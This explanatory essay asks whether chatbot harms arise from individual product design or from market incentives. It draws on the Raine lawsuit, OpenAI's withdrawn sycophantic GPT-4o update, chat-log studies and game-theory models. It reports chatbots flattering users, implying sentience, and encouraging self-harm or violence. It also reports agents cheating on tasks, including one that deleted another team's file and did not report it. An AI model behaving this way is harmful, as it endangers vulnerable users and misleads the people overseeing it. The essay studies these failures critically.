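# Are Chatbot Harms Caused by Individual Products or by the Market That Produces Them?

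## What does it mean to say that harm lies in a product or in a market?

A chatbot is a program that people talk to in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. About half of American adults use chatbots and 14% use them for companionship or emotional support, according to Pew figures in *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, the technology commission of Virginia's legislature. Since 2024 a growing number of families and state governments have sued, claiming that chatbots injured or endangered their users. People who agree that the harm is real disagree about whether it comes from the way a company built its chatbot or from the market the company sells into, meaning the rivals, revenue sources and laws that make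 one design more profitable than another.

Part of the dispute stems from how developers train chatbots. After its initial training on text, a model converses poorly, so developers tune it on human approval. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers use those choices to train a second model to predict human preferences, then adjust the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so the method can produce sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or validate beyond what the facts warrant. JCOTS loosely describes the method as optimising for engagement, which is how often and how long people use a product. But raters reward answers they like, and an answer can please someone without keeping them online longer. A firm with no interest in how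 long people use its chatbot could therefore still produce a flattering one.

### One case, two explanations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for homework. He began confiding in it about anxiety and then about suicide, and he died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* contains two explanations of his death.

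One explanation is that the product was badly designed. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, had a memory feature that stored personal details and was on by default. The model expressed empathy in the first person, validated what he wrote and often invited him to keep talking. The Raines also point to a change in OpenAI's written rules. From 2022 the rules called for an outright refusal on self-harm. On May 8, 2024, OpenAI replaced them with rules saying that the chatbot should offer crisis resources but "should not change or quit the conversation". The Raines argue that OpenAI could easily have made ChatGPT stop conversations about self-harm, since it already refused requests for copyrighted text.

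The other explanation is that OpenAI was racing Google. The Raines allege that in spring 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, learned that Google would unveil a new Gemini model on May 14. They say he moved the launch of GPT-4o, which had been planned for later that year, up to May 13. The company then squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, they allege, and Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI had a lot to gain financially, and its valuation rose from $86 billion to $300 billion in under a year. If this explanation is right, restoring the old refusal rule would fix one model, but the next would be built under the same competitive pressure.

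OpenAI contests these allegations. Families suing the company over deaths were still arguing their claims before a San Francisco court at the start of December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*.

Self-harm is the gravest of the alleged harms, but JCOTS also lists delusional spirals, in which users believe a chatbot's fabrications and withdraw from other people, and emotional dependence, in which users become so attached that a software update causes grief. Other alleged harms involve bad advice and privacy. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for tapering off the medication that kept her alive. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes a proposed class action over the collection of children's data,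 filed in the same October week that eight state attorneys general sued the company. These harms probably don't all have the same origin. A wrong dose can come from an error that competition doesn't explain, while data collection has an obvious commercial motive.

### Four layers

The Raines' two explanations differ mainly in how far back from the conversation they reach. Four layers are worth keeping apart.

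The product's design is closest to the user and includes its training, written rules, memory, safeguards and interface. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) traces harms back to product traits, and those traits back to their causes. One such trait is that a relationship with a chatbot has no natural endpoint, and the paper lists commercial incentives to maximise engagement among the causes.

Those incentives come from the business model, the way a firm earns its money. OpenAI had several sources: Adam had a paid subscription, investors paid for growth, and in January 2026 the company decided to put advertising into ChatGPT. Goutbeek (2026), an AI fellow at the European Policy Centre, argues that advertising brings in the same structural incentives that degraded social media. This is more a prediction based on social media than a measurement of what advertising has done to chatbots. Engagement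 can also give a firm useful data. The Center for Humane Technology's *Racing to the Wrong Finish Line* quotes the venture capital firm a16z, an investor in the companion-chatbot company Character.AI, on how users' conversations feed back into the underlying model and improve it. A flat subscription gives a firm some reason to limit use, because longer chats cost more to run while the fee stays the same.

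Market structure is how many firms compete, how large they are, how easily new firms can enter, and how easily users can switch. Google's May 14 launch date matters to the Raine case only because of market structure, since a monopolist would have had no rival's launch to beat.

All of this takes place within a legal environment. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) compares how American products reach the public. A new drug takes about nine years to pass the required trials and a medical device about seven, whereas information technology gets minimal oversight, even when it affects health. The law has since begun to change. JCOTS counted 16 states that had passed chatbot legislation by the end of July 2026.

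Economists have related markets to the behavior of firms through the structure-conduct-performance view, which Edward Mason at Harvard and Joe Bain at Berkeley developed from the 1930s to the 1950s. In this view, structure (the number and size of firms, the barriers to entry) shapes conduct (prices, product design, advertising), and conduct shapes performance, meaning how well the industry serves the public. In 1951 Bain compared American manufacturing industries and found higher profits where the eight largest firms made more than 70% of sales, which he took as a sign that concentration weakens competition. The main criticism is that conduct can also shape structure. Harold Demsetz argued in 1973 that better firms grow larger and earn more, so concentration and high profits can both result from good conduct. A harmful chatbot design could also concentrate a market. If people like being flattered,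 the most flattering product may win the most users. Finding harm in a concentrated market would therefore not show that concentration had caused it.

### Three questions

People arguing about chatbots tend to switch between three questions, often within a sentence: what caused the harm, who is responsible for it, and where an intervention would work best.

Epidemiologists have a workable definition of cause. *Educational note*, a short guide to types of causes, quotes one version: had the cause been altered, "the effect would have been changed". By this definition, a single death can have many causes. The refusal rule, the launch date, the lack of any testing requirement and Adam's own distress could all be causes of the same death, and showing that one of them is a cause doesn't rule out the others.

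Responsibility is narrower, because it depends on who owed what to whom. In a court filing quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*, OpenAI attributes the harm, so far as it had any "cause", to Adam's misuse of ChatGPT, and notes that the terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm. This is worded as a claim about causes, but breaking the terms of use bears on blame. OpenAI adds in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that its response includes difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances. Even if those facts are all accurate, a different design could still have changed the outcome.

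The best place to intervene can be far from the most obvious cause. People with the inherited disorder phenylketonuria lack an enzyme they need to process phenylalanine, a component of protein, and they develop intellectual disability if untreated. The obvious cause is a genetic mutation, for which nobody is to blame, but Vineis and Kriebel (2006) note in *Causal models in epidemiology* that a careful diet prevents the disability.

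The same can happen with chatbots. OpenAI might bear full responsibility for Adam Raine's death, and a measure that changes the conditions all competing companies face might still save more lives than a verdict against OpenAI. Or the race between companies might be the deeper cause, and the most useful step this year might still be a change to one company's chatbot, because a company can change its own software far sooner than a legislature can change a market. *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research* criticises the Global Burden of Disease, a worldwide tally of ill health, on related grounds. The tally assigns one "proximal" cause to each loss of health, which makes causes look independent when they are not and obscures the various ways people could have prevented the loss.

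The causes of one person's harm are also easy to confuse with the causes of a rate of harm across many people. *Historical perspective* recounts that the epidemiologist Syme taught his students to separate why one group has a higher rate of disease than another from why one member of a group falls ill and another does not. Vineis and Kriebel point out that no one can attribute a particular patient's lung cancer to cigarettes with certainty, yet the lung cancer epidemic would not have occurred without them. The Raine suit concerns one boy, whereas claims about the race for users are mostly about rates. A court could find the race irrelevant to one death even if the race was raising the number of deaths overall.

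### Two tests

*Unraveling Causality* (Suzuki, 2025) distinguishes models of causation used to answer "what if?" from those used to answer "why does it happen?" The dispute over chatbots requires two kinds of answers to "what if?"

The product test holds the market fixed and varies the product. A researcher compares chatbots that face the same rivals, revenue sources and laws, or one chatbot before and after a redesign. If the rate of harm differs, design affects harm, and firms under the same market pressure could choose between designs.

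The market test starts with the same chatbot each time and varies what its maker earns from long conversations, how many rivals the maker has or what duties the law imposes. The firm may respond by running the same software differently, with session limits or stricter age checks, or by redesigning it over the following months. Keeping the software fixed throughout would rule out by definition the main claim of the market's critics, that commercial pressure changes designs.

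Nobody can run either test cleanly on the Raine case, though the complaint contains a rough version of the product test. In February 2025, OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and placed it under a heading about taking extra care. The Raines say Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. The firm was the same and the market was roughly the same, but Adam's distress was worsening over those weeks, which could by itself have made him use the chatbot more. The market test would require knowing how 2024 would have gone if Google had announced nothing in May.

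### Why there is no percentage split

Harm can be divided into percentages, say 60% product and 40% market, only if the effects of the two causes add together. They would not add if serious harm appeared only when a risky design and a strong engagement incentive coincided. In that case, a firm that earned nothing from long conversations might run the same flattering model with session limits and a quick handover to a crisis line. A firm with a strong incentive to increase engagement might also do little damage if its chatbot reliably stopped when it should. The figures below are invented and give serious harms per 100,000 users.

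| | Weak engagement incentive | Strong engagement incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious design | 0 | 0 |
| Risky design | 0 | 12 |

Making the design cautious would prevent all 12 harms, and so would weakening the incentive while leaving the design alone. Each factor therefore accounts for 100% of the harm, which makes 200% in total. If we start instead from a cautious design and a weak incentive, the first factor we change adds no harm and the second adds all 12, in either order. Averaging the two orders gives a 50–50 split, but that split comes from the averaging rule, and a regulator could not learn from it what either measure achieves.

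By contrast, if a risky design alone causes 5 harms, a strong incentive alone causes 7, and both together cause 12, the design accounts for 5 of the 12 whichever cause is counted first, so the harms can be meaningfully divided between the two. Which of these cases chatbots resemble is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between, say, delusion and bad medical advice.

Medicine has real examples of the all-or-nothing pattern. Vineis and Kriebel explain that people with an inherited deficiency of the enzyme G6PD have no symptoms until they eat fava beans, and then develop severe anaemia. The beans don't affect anyone else. Vineis and Kriebel also point out that a cause looks stronger or weaker depending on how common the other causes it acts with are. In a town where everybody ate fava beans, the deficiency would look like the only cause of the anaemia.

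If every large chatbot company already faces a strong engagement incentive, researchers can observe only the right-hand column of the table. They will see 0 harms with a cautious design and 12 with a risky one, and attribute the whole difference to design. A strong result on the product test is therefore good evidence that design matters, but very little evidence about whether the market does. Where designs are all alike, researchers can just as easily make the reverse error and attribute the whole difference to the market.

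People make the same mistake with published percentages for diseases. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes how people have seen a figure of about 25% for the major known risk factors in breast cancer and concluded that the other 75% has no known cause. That conclusion does not follow when causes interact, because the same case may require both a known and an unknown factor.

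### Who holds which position

Design-focused reformers want to treat a chatbot like any other manufactured product. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, compares chatbots to a charger that starts a fire or an airbag that fails. In early 2026 it released a model bill with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. JCOTS likewise advises Virginia to regulate design features rather than content. A law of this kind rests on a diagnosis about products, but it binds every company and is therefore a market-level measure by the definition above, so the camps disagree more about causes than about remedies.

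Incentive-focused reformers doubt that firms can stay safe while their rivals do not. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* argues that no company running companion bots can act safely alone, because it will lose to competitors who want the same users. The proposed remedy is pre-market approval, backed by a power to recall products already on sale, so that safe design is no longer a competitive disadvantage. Goutbeek is also in this group, but worries mainly about advertising. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) contrasts rules about what companion chatbots may output with systemic regulation of platform design and business models, which it describes as still largely aspirational. The weak point in the reformers' position is the claim that a safe firm must lose users, which Brookings states as fact but is a prediction that evidence could overturn.

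Some campaigners locate the harm in both the product and the market. The Center for Humane Technology, which advised the plaintiff in a suit against Character.AI, traces such deaths to design choices, and in the same statement traces those choices to a race between companies. Its policy director writes in *Reckless Race for AI Market Share Forces Dangerous Products on Millions* (Carlton, 2025) that the reported harms are connected by how the whole industry designs its products, not by any specific chatbot. In a Tech Justice Law Project press release, she calls Adam Raine's death the "inevitable outcome" of an industry focused on market dominance. The two views are in some tension, because if the industry made the outcome inevitable, OpenAI had little real choice, and a lawsuit about its choices is somewhat weaker. They are easier to reconcile if the claim is only that competition made a bad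 choice more tempting and OpenAI still made it.

Sceptics doubt that anyone has established either cause. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees "little agreement on the often vague harms of chatbots" and complains that critics leave out the benefits. Her examples include 30 users of the companion app Replika who credited it with stopping them from attempting suicide, though she grants that these are anecdotes. She prefers responses that companies are already making, such as parental controls. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) goes further and presents the market itself as the remedy, arguing that competition among chatbots and other sources of information can correct most risks from their content. That is plausible for a false claim about history, which a user can check elsewhere, but much less plausible for a teenager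 who has stopped talking to anyone else.

The sceptics have a point about the evidence, as JCOTS largely concedes. The commission found little scientific support so far for a population-wide causal link between design features and emotional harm, and it describes studies with small samples, short durations and products that change while researchers study them. It recommends legislation anyway, partly because it concludes that with social media, voluntary commitments mostly failed and a lack of public data delayed intervention. Huddleston, facing similar uncertainty, fears that an early law would freeze useful products along with dangerous ones. Better studies would narrow that disagreement, but some of it is about whether legislating too early would be worse than legislating too late.

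## How much of the harm can be traced to the design of particular chatbots?

Tests show large differences between chatbots whose developers face the same market conditions, which suggests that those conditions alone don't determine how chatbots behave. In August 2026 Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published an evaluation of 77 versions of models from eight developers. Its researchers ran more than 50,000 conversations between the models and 157 simulated users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic, and had automated judges score the replies. All eight developers were competing for users, but the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in anywhere from roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model.

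*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) gave five models the same escalating conversation with a delusional user, so only the model varied. 404 Media reported that GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro fell into a high-risk group, while the newest GPT model and Claude were the safest. Chatbots also differ in how often they give bad medical advice, though by less. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a study by Rachel Draelos and colleagues in which 16 physicians assessed 888 chatbot answers to patients' questions. The physicians rated 21.6% of Claude's answers problematic, compared with 43.2% for Meta's Llama.

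Comparing two models from one company also removes differences between companies. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared ChatGPT-4o with its successor, ChatGPT-5, using 56 conversations of 20 turns each. In the ordinary chat app, the newer model flattered less and reinforced delusions less, which the researchers attributed to OpenAI's policy choices. They also found that the same model could behave quite differently in the app and through the API, which software developers and most automated tests use. Exact percentages from API tests, including Transluce's figures above, may therefore not hold for people using the app.

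The widest gap between models comes from a different kind of test, of how often AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, cheat instead of doing the job. The security startup Gray Swan included it in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests launched on December 1, 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one example, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was using, then finished without reporting it. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs, so rates differed widely even between models from one company, with the same rivals and investors.

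That result counts against the idea that a company's market position determines how its models behave. But it measures agents cheating on tasks, not harm to people who chat. The commercial incentives differ too, because a business that pays for an agent loses out when the agent cheats, whereas a person may enjoy a chatbot's flattery and keep using it. The two Google models also differ in more than the care that went into them, since Flash is the company's faster, cheaper line. Gray Swan has separate tests for sycophancy and for dark patterns, which are design tricks that steer users against their own interests. These tests are closer to the harms at issue here. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% on sycophancy and 30.7% on dark patterns.

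### How particular features can do harm

Differences in failure rates don't show which features cause the failures. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence from real cases. It analyzes the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from a chatbot, or whose families had. Many came from a support group, and some had already appeared in news stories. One of the 19 died by suicide. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, about 81% of them with GPT-4o. The team created 28 labels for kinds of message and used a Gemini model to apply them. On a sample of 560 messages, the model agreed with the human majority 77.9% of the time. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages.

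Sycophancy was the most common behaviour in the logs, and tuning on user approval probably explains much of it. The researchers found it in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, though the paper also gives a figure of more than 80%. In 37.5% of messages, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation, as when it told someone that an idea was the kind that becomes intellectual property worth billions. Often, the user offered a half-formed thought and the chatbot restated it, enlarged it and called it unique, which gave the user something grander to build on in the next message. The overall rate overstates the flattery, because the team's definition of sycophancy includes summarising what the user has just said, as good listeners also do.

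A chatbot that speaks of its own feelings gives users a reason to value its approval as they would a friend's or a lover's. In the logs, 21.2% of chatbot messages implied that the chatbot was sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it back within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to imply that it was sentient. Not every human-like feature has mattered, however. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The study found that ChatGPT's lifelike new voice, which sighed and paused for breath, made no difference. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes, although heavy use can be a symptom of distress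 as well as a cause.

Follow-up questions encourage that heavier use. When a chatbot ends each reply with a question or an offer, carrying on takes less effort than stopping. One chatbot in the logs told a user that an idea had huge potential and asked whether they should explore it more deeply together. Moore and colleagues did not label follow-up questions, but they measured how much conversation followed other kinds of message. The rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its sentience. These are correlations, and someone falling in love with a chatbot might have kept writing whatever it replied.

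Long conversations can also weaken safeguards. A model generates each reply from the conversation so far, so after hundreds of messages, a long record of agreement can counteract its safety training. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could "degrade" in long chats. In the logs, when users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts, it encouraged them in a third of cases, though another passage in the paper puts the figure at 17%.

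*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of conversation length directly by replaying parts of real conversations from 18 people who had reported harm and having newer models write the next reply. With GPT-5.4, including more of the earlier conversation made delusional replies more common and made the model less likely to discourage violence. The effect persisted after the researchers allowed for the build-up of earlier chatbot replies, so imitation of those replies can't fully explain it. However, 404 Media reported that the safer models in the five-model comparison became more cautious as the chat went on, so longer conversations don't inevitably make models less safe.

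Safeguards can also fail while appearing to work. Axios' *Study* (2026), a news report on Transluce's results, describes replies that urge the user to seek support but also supply the suicide-related story or farewell note the user asked for. A company that checked only whether its chatbot mentioned a hotline would count those replies as successes.

Memory carries these effects from one conversation to the next. Without it, each chat starts fresh, and a user with a strange theory has some chance of getting a less enthusiastic response. Some of the people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied devised rituals and coded messages to bring back "their" chatbot in every new session. There is little evidence about the memory feature itself. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so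 broadly. For *DelusionEval*, researchers replayed the conversations on GPT-4o, which had produced most of the originals, and it behaved substantially better than it had the first time. Some improvement was inevitable because they had picked conversations that went badly, but the replay also left out memory, which may explain part of the rest.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's account of an update it withdrew within days of release shows how a training decision changes a model's behaviour. During reinforcement learning, the company scores the model's answers on correctness, safety and whether users like them, among other things. The weight given to each of these reward signals shapes the finished model.

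OpenAI's April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably made the model more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the updated chatbot validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

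OpenAI's checks failed to stop the sycophantic version from launching. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although the company's written rules discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the other, positive results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

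The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

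This is close to an ideal test of the product's effect, because OpenAI's rivals, revenue sources and legal duties were the same on Friday as on Wednesday, yet its chatbot behaved very differently. But OpenAI's account covers only the change in behaviour and contains no figures on whether anybody came to harm that weekend. An update that lasted a few days also could not have contributed much to breakdowns that built up over months.

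Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report that by April 2025 the share of people who returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure inside the company. Of several candidate versions that had passed the intelligence and safety evaluations, one known internally as HH stood out in A/B testing because users preferred its answers and more of them came back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate people, but OpenAI gave more weight to the performance metrics. OpenAI's account mentions usage patterns only as one of several things that A/B tests track.

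The withdrawal also fixed less than it seemed to. OpenAI went back to a version from late March called GG, because going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding. Sam Altman described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. GG then became the default for hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI has since removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app, though in August 2026 developers could still use it through the API.

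Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that safety researchers also met resistance after the study with MIT, when they suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small, the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, and the idea was set aside for months. In October 2025, after a safer model was released, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the model wasn't connecting with users and that competitive pressure had never been greater. A memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

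A product decision led to the flattery, and a metric with obvious commercial value guided that decision. This isn't enough to show that competition was the cause, because a monopolist could also track daily visits. Anthropic, which faced many of the same rivals, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI could have done so too.

### What case reports can and cannot establish

Sceptics point out that suicide and psychosis have many causes, and that a chatbot may be present without being one of them. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) notes that many people with reported "AI psychosis", a loose term for psychotic symptoms linked to heavy chatbot use, already had mental health conditions. Doctors have seen patients with emerging psychosis or mania who used chatbots excessively, but it is hard to establish which came first. Mania may itself lead to heavy use, since people entering a manic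 episode sleep little and talk a lot, and a chatbot is available all night.

Case reports are also a poor guide to rates. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT then had 800 million weekly users. By a common estimate, about 25 in 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, 200,000 of those users would develop one each year even if ChatGPT had no effect, and many would have been chatting with it at the time. But even a 5% increase in risk from ChatGPT would still mean 10,000 extra cases a year, and journalists collecting stories could not tell them apart from the other 200,000.

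Larger figures still don't show how much harm a chatbot's design causes. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but that figure includes people who would have been ill anyway. The chat-log study by Moore and colleagues can't be used to estimate a rate either, because it excluded logs with no evidence of delusions and had no comparison group of contented users. GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the chats, but that may only be because it was the default model. According to SmarterArticles, a review in *npj Digital Medicine* of 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots found that it remains unclear how often sycophancy occurs and how it affects users.

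*"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of "AI psychosis" cases at a large medical centre were people in their first episode of psychosis. This complicates the argument from earlier illness, because these people were not long-term patients who had found a new subject for old delusions. Still, first episodes have always happened, mostly to young people, and most young people now have a chatbot on their phone, so some first episodes would involve a chatbot even if it didn't cause them.

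The sceptics' doubts apply most to the claim that a chatbot's replies make people ill. There is much stronger evidence that a chatbot's design affects its replies, because researchers can give several models the same conversation and compare their responses. Researchers also don't need a population rate to judge a reply that helps a suicidal person plan self-harm, because it is a serious failure even if it happens once.

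### Rose's distinction

Even if bad replies were shown to cause illness, comparing products would reveal only some of the causes. In his 1985 paper "Sick Individuals and Sick Populations", the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose illustrated the problem by comparing the blood pressure of London civil servants with that of Kenyan nomads. Pressure varied within both groups, but the whole range was higher in London. The reasons one civil servant had higher pressure than another, such as genes, need not explain why the civil servants as a group had higher pressure than the nomads. Rose also imagined a country where everyone smokes 20 cigarettes a day. Studies comparing its inhabitants would lead researchers to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because genes would be the only relevant difference between them.

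Similarly, comparing chatbots cannot reveal a cause that affects them all equally. In Transluce's tests of older models, GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of simulated conversations. Comparing those three might explain the 13-percentage-point difference between them, but not why even the best of them failed more than two-thirds of the time. Anthropic's early test for sycophancy had evidently not been enough to prevent such failures. Myra Cheng and colleagues likewise found sycophancy in all 11 models they compared.

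However, a failure common to every product need not come from the market. The companies also shared a training method that rewards pleasing answers, and they may all have been ignorant of how delusional conversations develop. The later fall to between 2% and 36% shows that competition did not make the old rates unavoidable, because the companies were still competing. But other pressures had grown in the meantime, as families sued and 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers in December 2025 demanding safeguards. Better engineering and a change in what companies stood to lose are both plausible explanations for the industry-wide improvement.

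Altman has written of serious problems for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this may understate the danger, since 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. Rose showed that a large number of people at slightly raised risk can produce more cases than a small number at high risk. If chatbot harm follows this pattern, safeguards that activate only when someone is plainly in crisis will miss most of it, and mild flattery in everyone's conversations will do more harm than its effect on any one person suggests.

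Flattery has also proved unusually persistent. Vladimir Gubailovsky, in the Russian magazine TechInsider, describes a Stanford study of how known weaknesses of language models have changed over the years. Almost half of them disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invent references. Three weaknesses grew worse, including the tendency to agree with the user. Better engineering alone doesn't easily explain this difference. People resent a made-up reference when they discover it, but many enjoy being told they are right, so every developer has a stronger commercial reason to fix invented references than to fix flattery.

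## How can competition lead firms to sell something more harmful than any of them would choose alone?

If flattery wins users, each chatbot company has a reason to keep it, even when all of them would earn more if none of them used it. Economists model this kind of situation as a game, in which each firm's earnings depend on its rivals' choices as well as its own.

### A game with two firms

Suppose two companies sell similar chatbots. Each can exploit engagement features, such as flattery, declarations of affection and a question at the end of every reply, or it can restrain them. The profit figures below are invented.

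| | B restrains | B exploits |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A earns 5, B earns 5 | A earns 2, B earns 7 |
| A exploits | A earns 7, B earns 2 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

If B restrains, A earns 5 by restraining and 7 by exploiting, because some of B's users switch to A. If B exploits, A earns 2 by restraining and 3 by exploiting. A earns more by exploiting in both cases, and B faces the same payoffs, so both exploit. Each earns 3, although each would have earned 5 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back doesn't solve it unless somebody can enforce the promise, because each company could still earn 7 instead of 5 by exploiting while the other kept its word.

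This argument depends on why both companies earn less when both exploit. Presumably, users stay roughly where they were because neither chatbot is more seductive than the other, while both companies pay for longer conversations and lose the customers who get hurt or fed up. A single owner of both chatbots would earn 10 in total by restraining both, 9 by exploiting with one and 6 by exploiting with both. It would restrain both, so the harm here comes from competition.

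But suppose that engagement features enlarge the whole market by keeping people in conversation when they would otherwise be asleep, and that two exploiting companies earn 6 each. The single owner would then earn 12 by exploiting, so it would exploit too. The harm would come from a business model that makes money from engagement, whoever runs it, rather than from competition. We can't tell from the game which case is closer to the real market.

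A penalty of 3 for exploiting makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. A company that exploits alone then earns 4 instead of 7, which is less than the 5 it would earn by restraining itself. If both exploit, each earns 0, which is less than the 2 it would earn by restraining itself. The penalty has to exceed 2 because a company gains 2 by exploiting when its rival is restrained (7 minus 5). It gains only 1 when its rival also exploits, so with a penalty of 1.5, each company does better by doing the opposite of the other, and the market ends up with one safe chatbot and one harmful one. With a penalty below 1, both companies still exploit. These are expected penalties, so if an exploiting company has a one-in-ten chance of having to pay, the sum must exceed 20.

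If both companies face a large enough penalty for exploiting, both restrain themselves, so neither pays the penalty and each earns 5 instead of 3. Firms in this situation therefore have a selfish reason to ask for regulation. But if only A faces the penalty, A restrains itself while B keeps exploiting, and A's earnings fall to 2.

All of this assumes that users move towards the exploiting product, which is why exploiting alone earns 7 and restraining alone earns 2. If users prefer the safer chatbot, a company that exploits alone might earn 4 and one that restrains alone might earn 6. Each company then earns more by restraining, whether its rival restrains (5 rather than 4) or exploits (6 rather than 3), so no penalty is needed. In a mixed case, exploiting alone earns 4 but restraining alone still earns only 2. Each company then does best by copying the other, and the market can settle on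 either design depending on what the companies expect of each other.

Real companies also compete every month, which can make restraint stable without any law. Suppose each company restrains itself until the other cheats, then exploits users forever afterwards. Cheating gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later month, so it is profitable only for a company that values next month's profit less than half as much as this month's. But this deterrent requires each company to notice the other's cheating. Prices are public, but rivals may take months to detect that a model has become slightly warmer. A new entrant also hasn't promised to restrain itself.

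### What the firms are paid for

Advertising seems to fit the game best, since a firm that sells ads earns more when people see more of them, although the details of chatbot advertising complicate this. According to Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, OpenAI charges advertisers per thousand views or per click, through an auction that gives weight to an ad's relevance to the conversation. Charging per view rewards volume, but charging per click rewards conversations that are close to a purchase, so an hour spent comparing laptops is probably worth more than an hour about a divorce. OpenAI also keeps ads away from mental health topics, so the most dangerous conversations earn it no advertising money directly. It still has an indirect incentive to keep those users coming back, because someone who returns every night for comfort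 will eventually ask about a product too.

Advertising can also degrade a chatbot that has no rivals. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, model a monopolist that sells both ads and subscriptions. Ads make its answers less useful because sponsorship can steer the advice or make people distrust it, and because worried users hold back details the chatbot needs. They cite a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants in which 27% said ads would make them less willing to use personalisation. But a better chatbot also makes each ad more valuable, so advertising can pay for decent service to people who would otherwise get none.

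In the model, without any race between companies, some users on fully ad-supported plans end up better off, while users on partly ad-supported and ad-free plans lose. The company lets its middle plans get worse, which gives ad-free subscribers less reason to switch down, so it charges them more for the same service.

A company that charges a flat subscription fee can gain from users' attachment even though long conversations cost it money. It needs people to renew, and someone who would grieve for a companion chatbot is less likely to cancel than someone who uses a chatbot twice a month. Free plans mix the advertising and subscription models. OpenAI lets free users avoid ads by upgrading or by accepting fewer messages a day (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026), and heavy users will find the lower limit hardest to accept.

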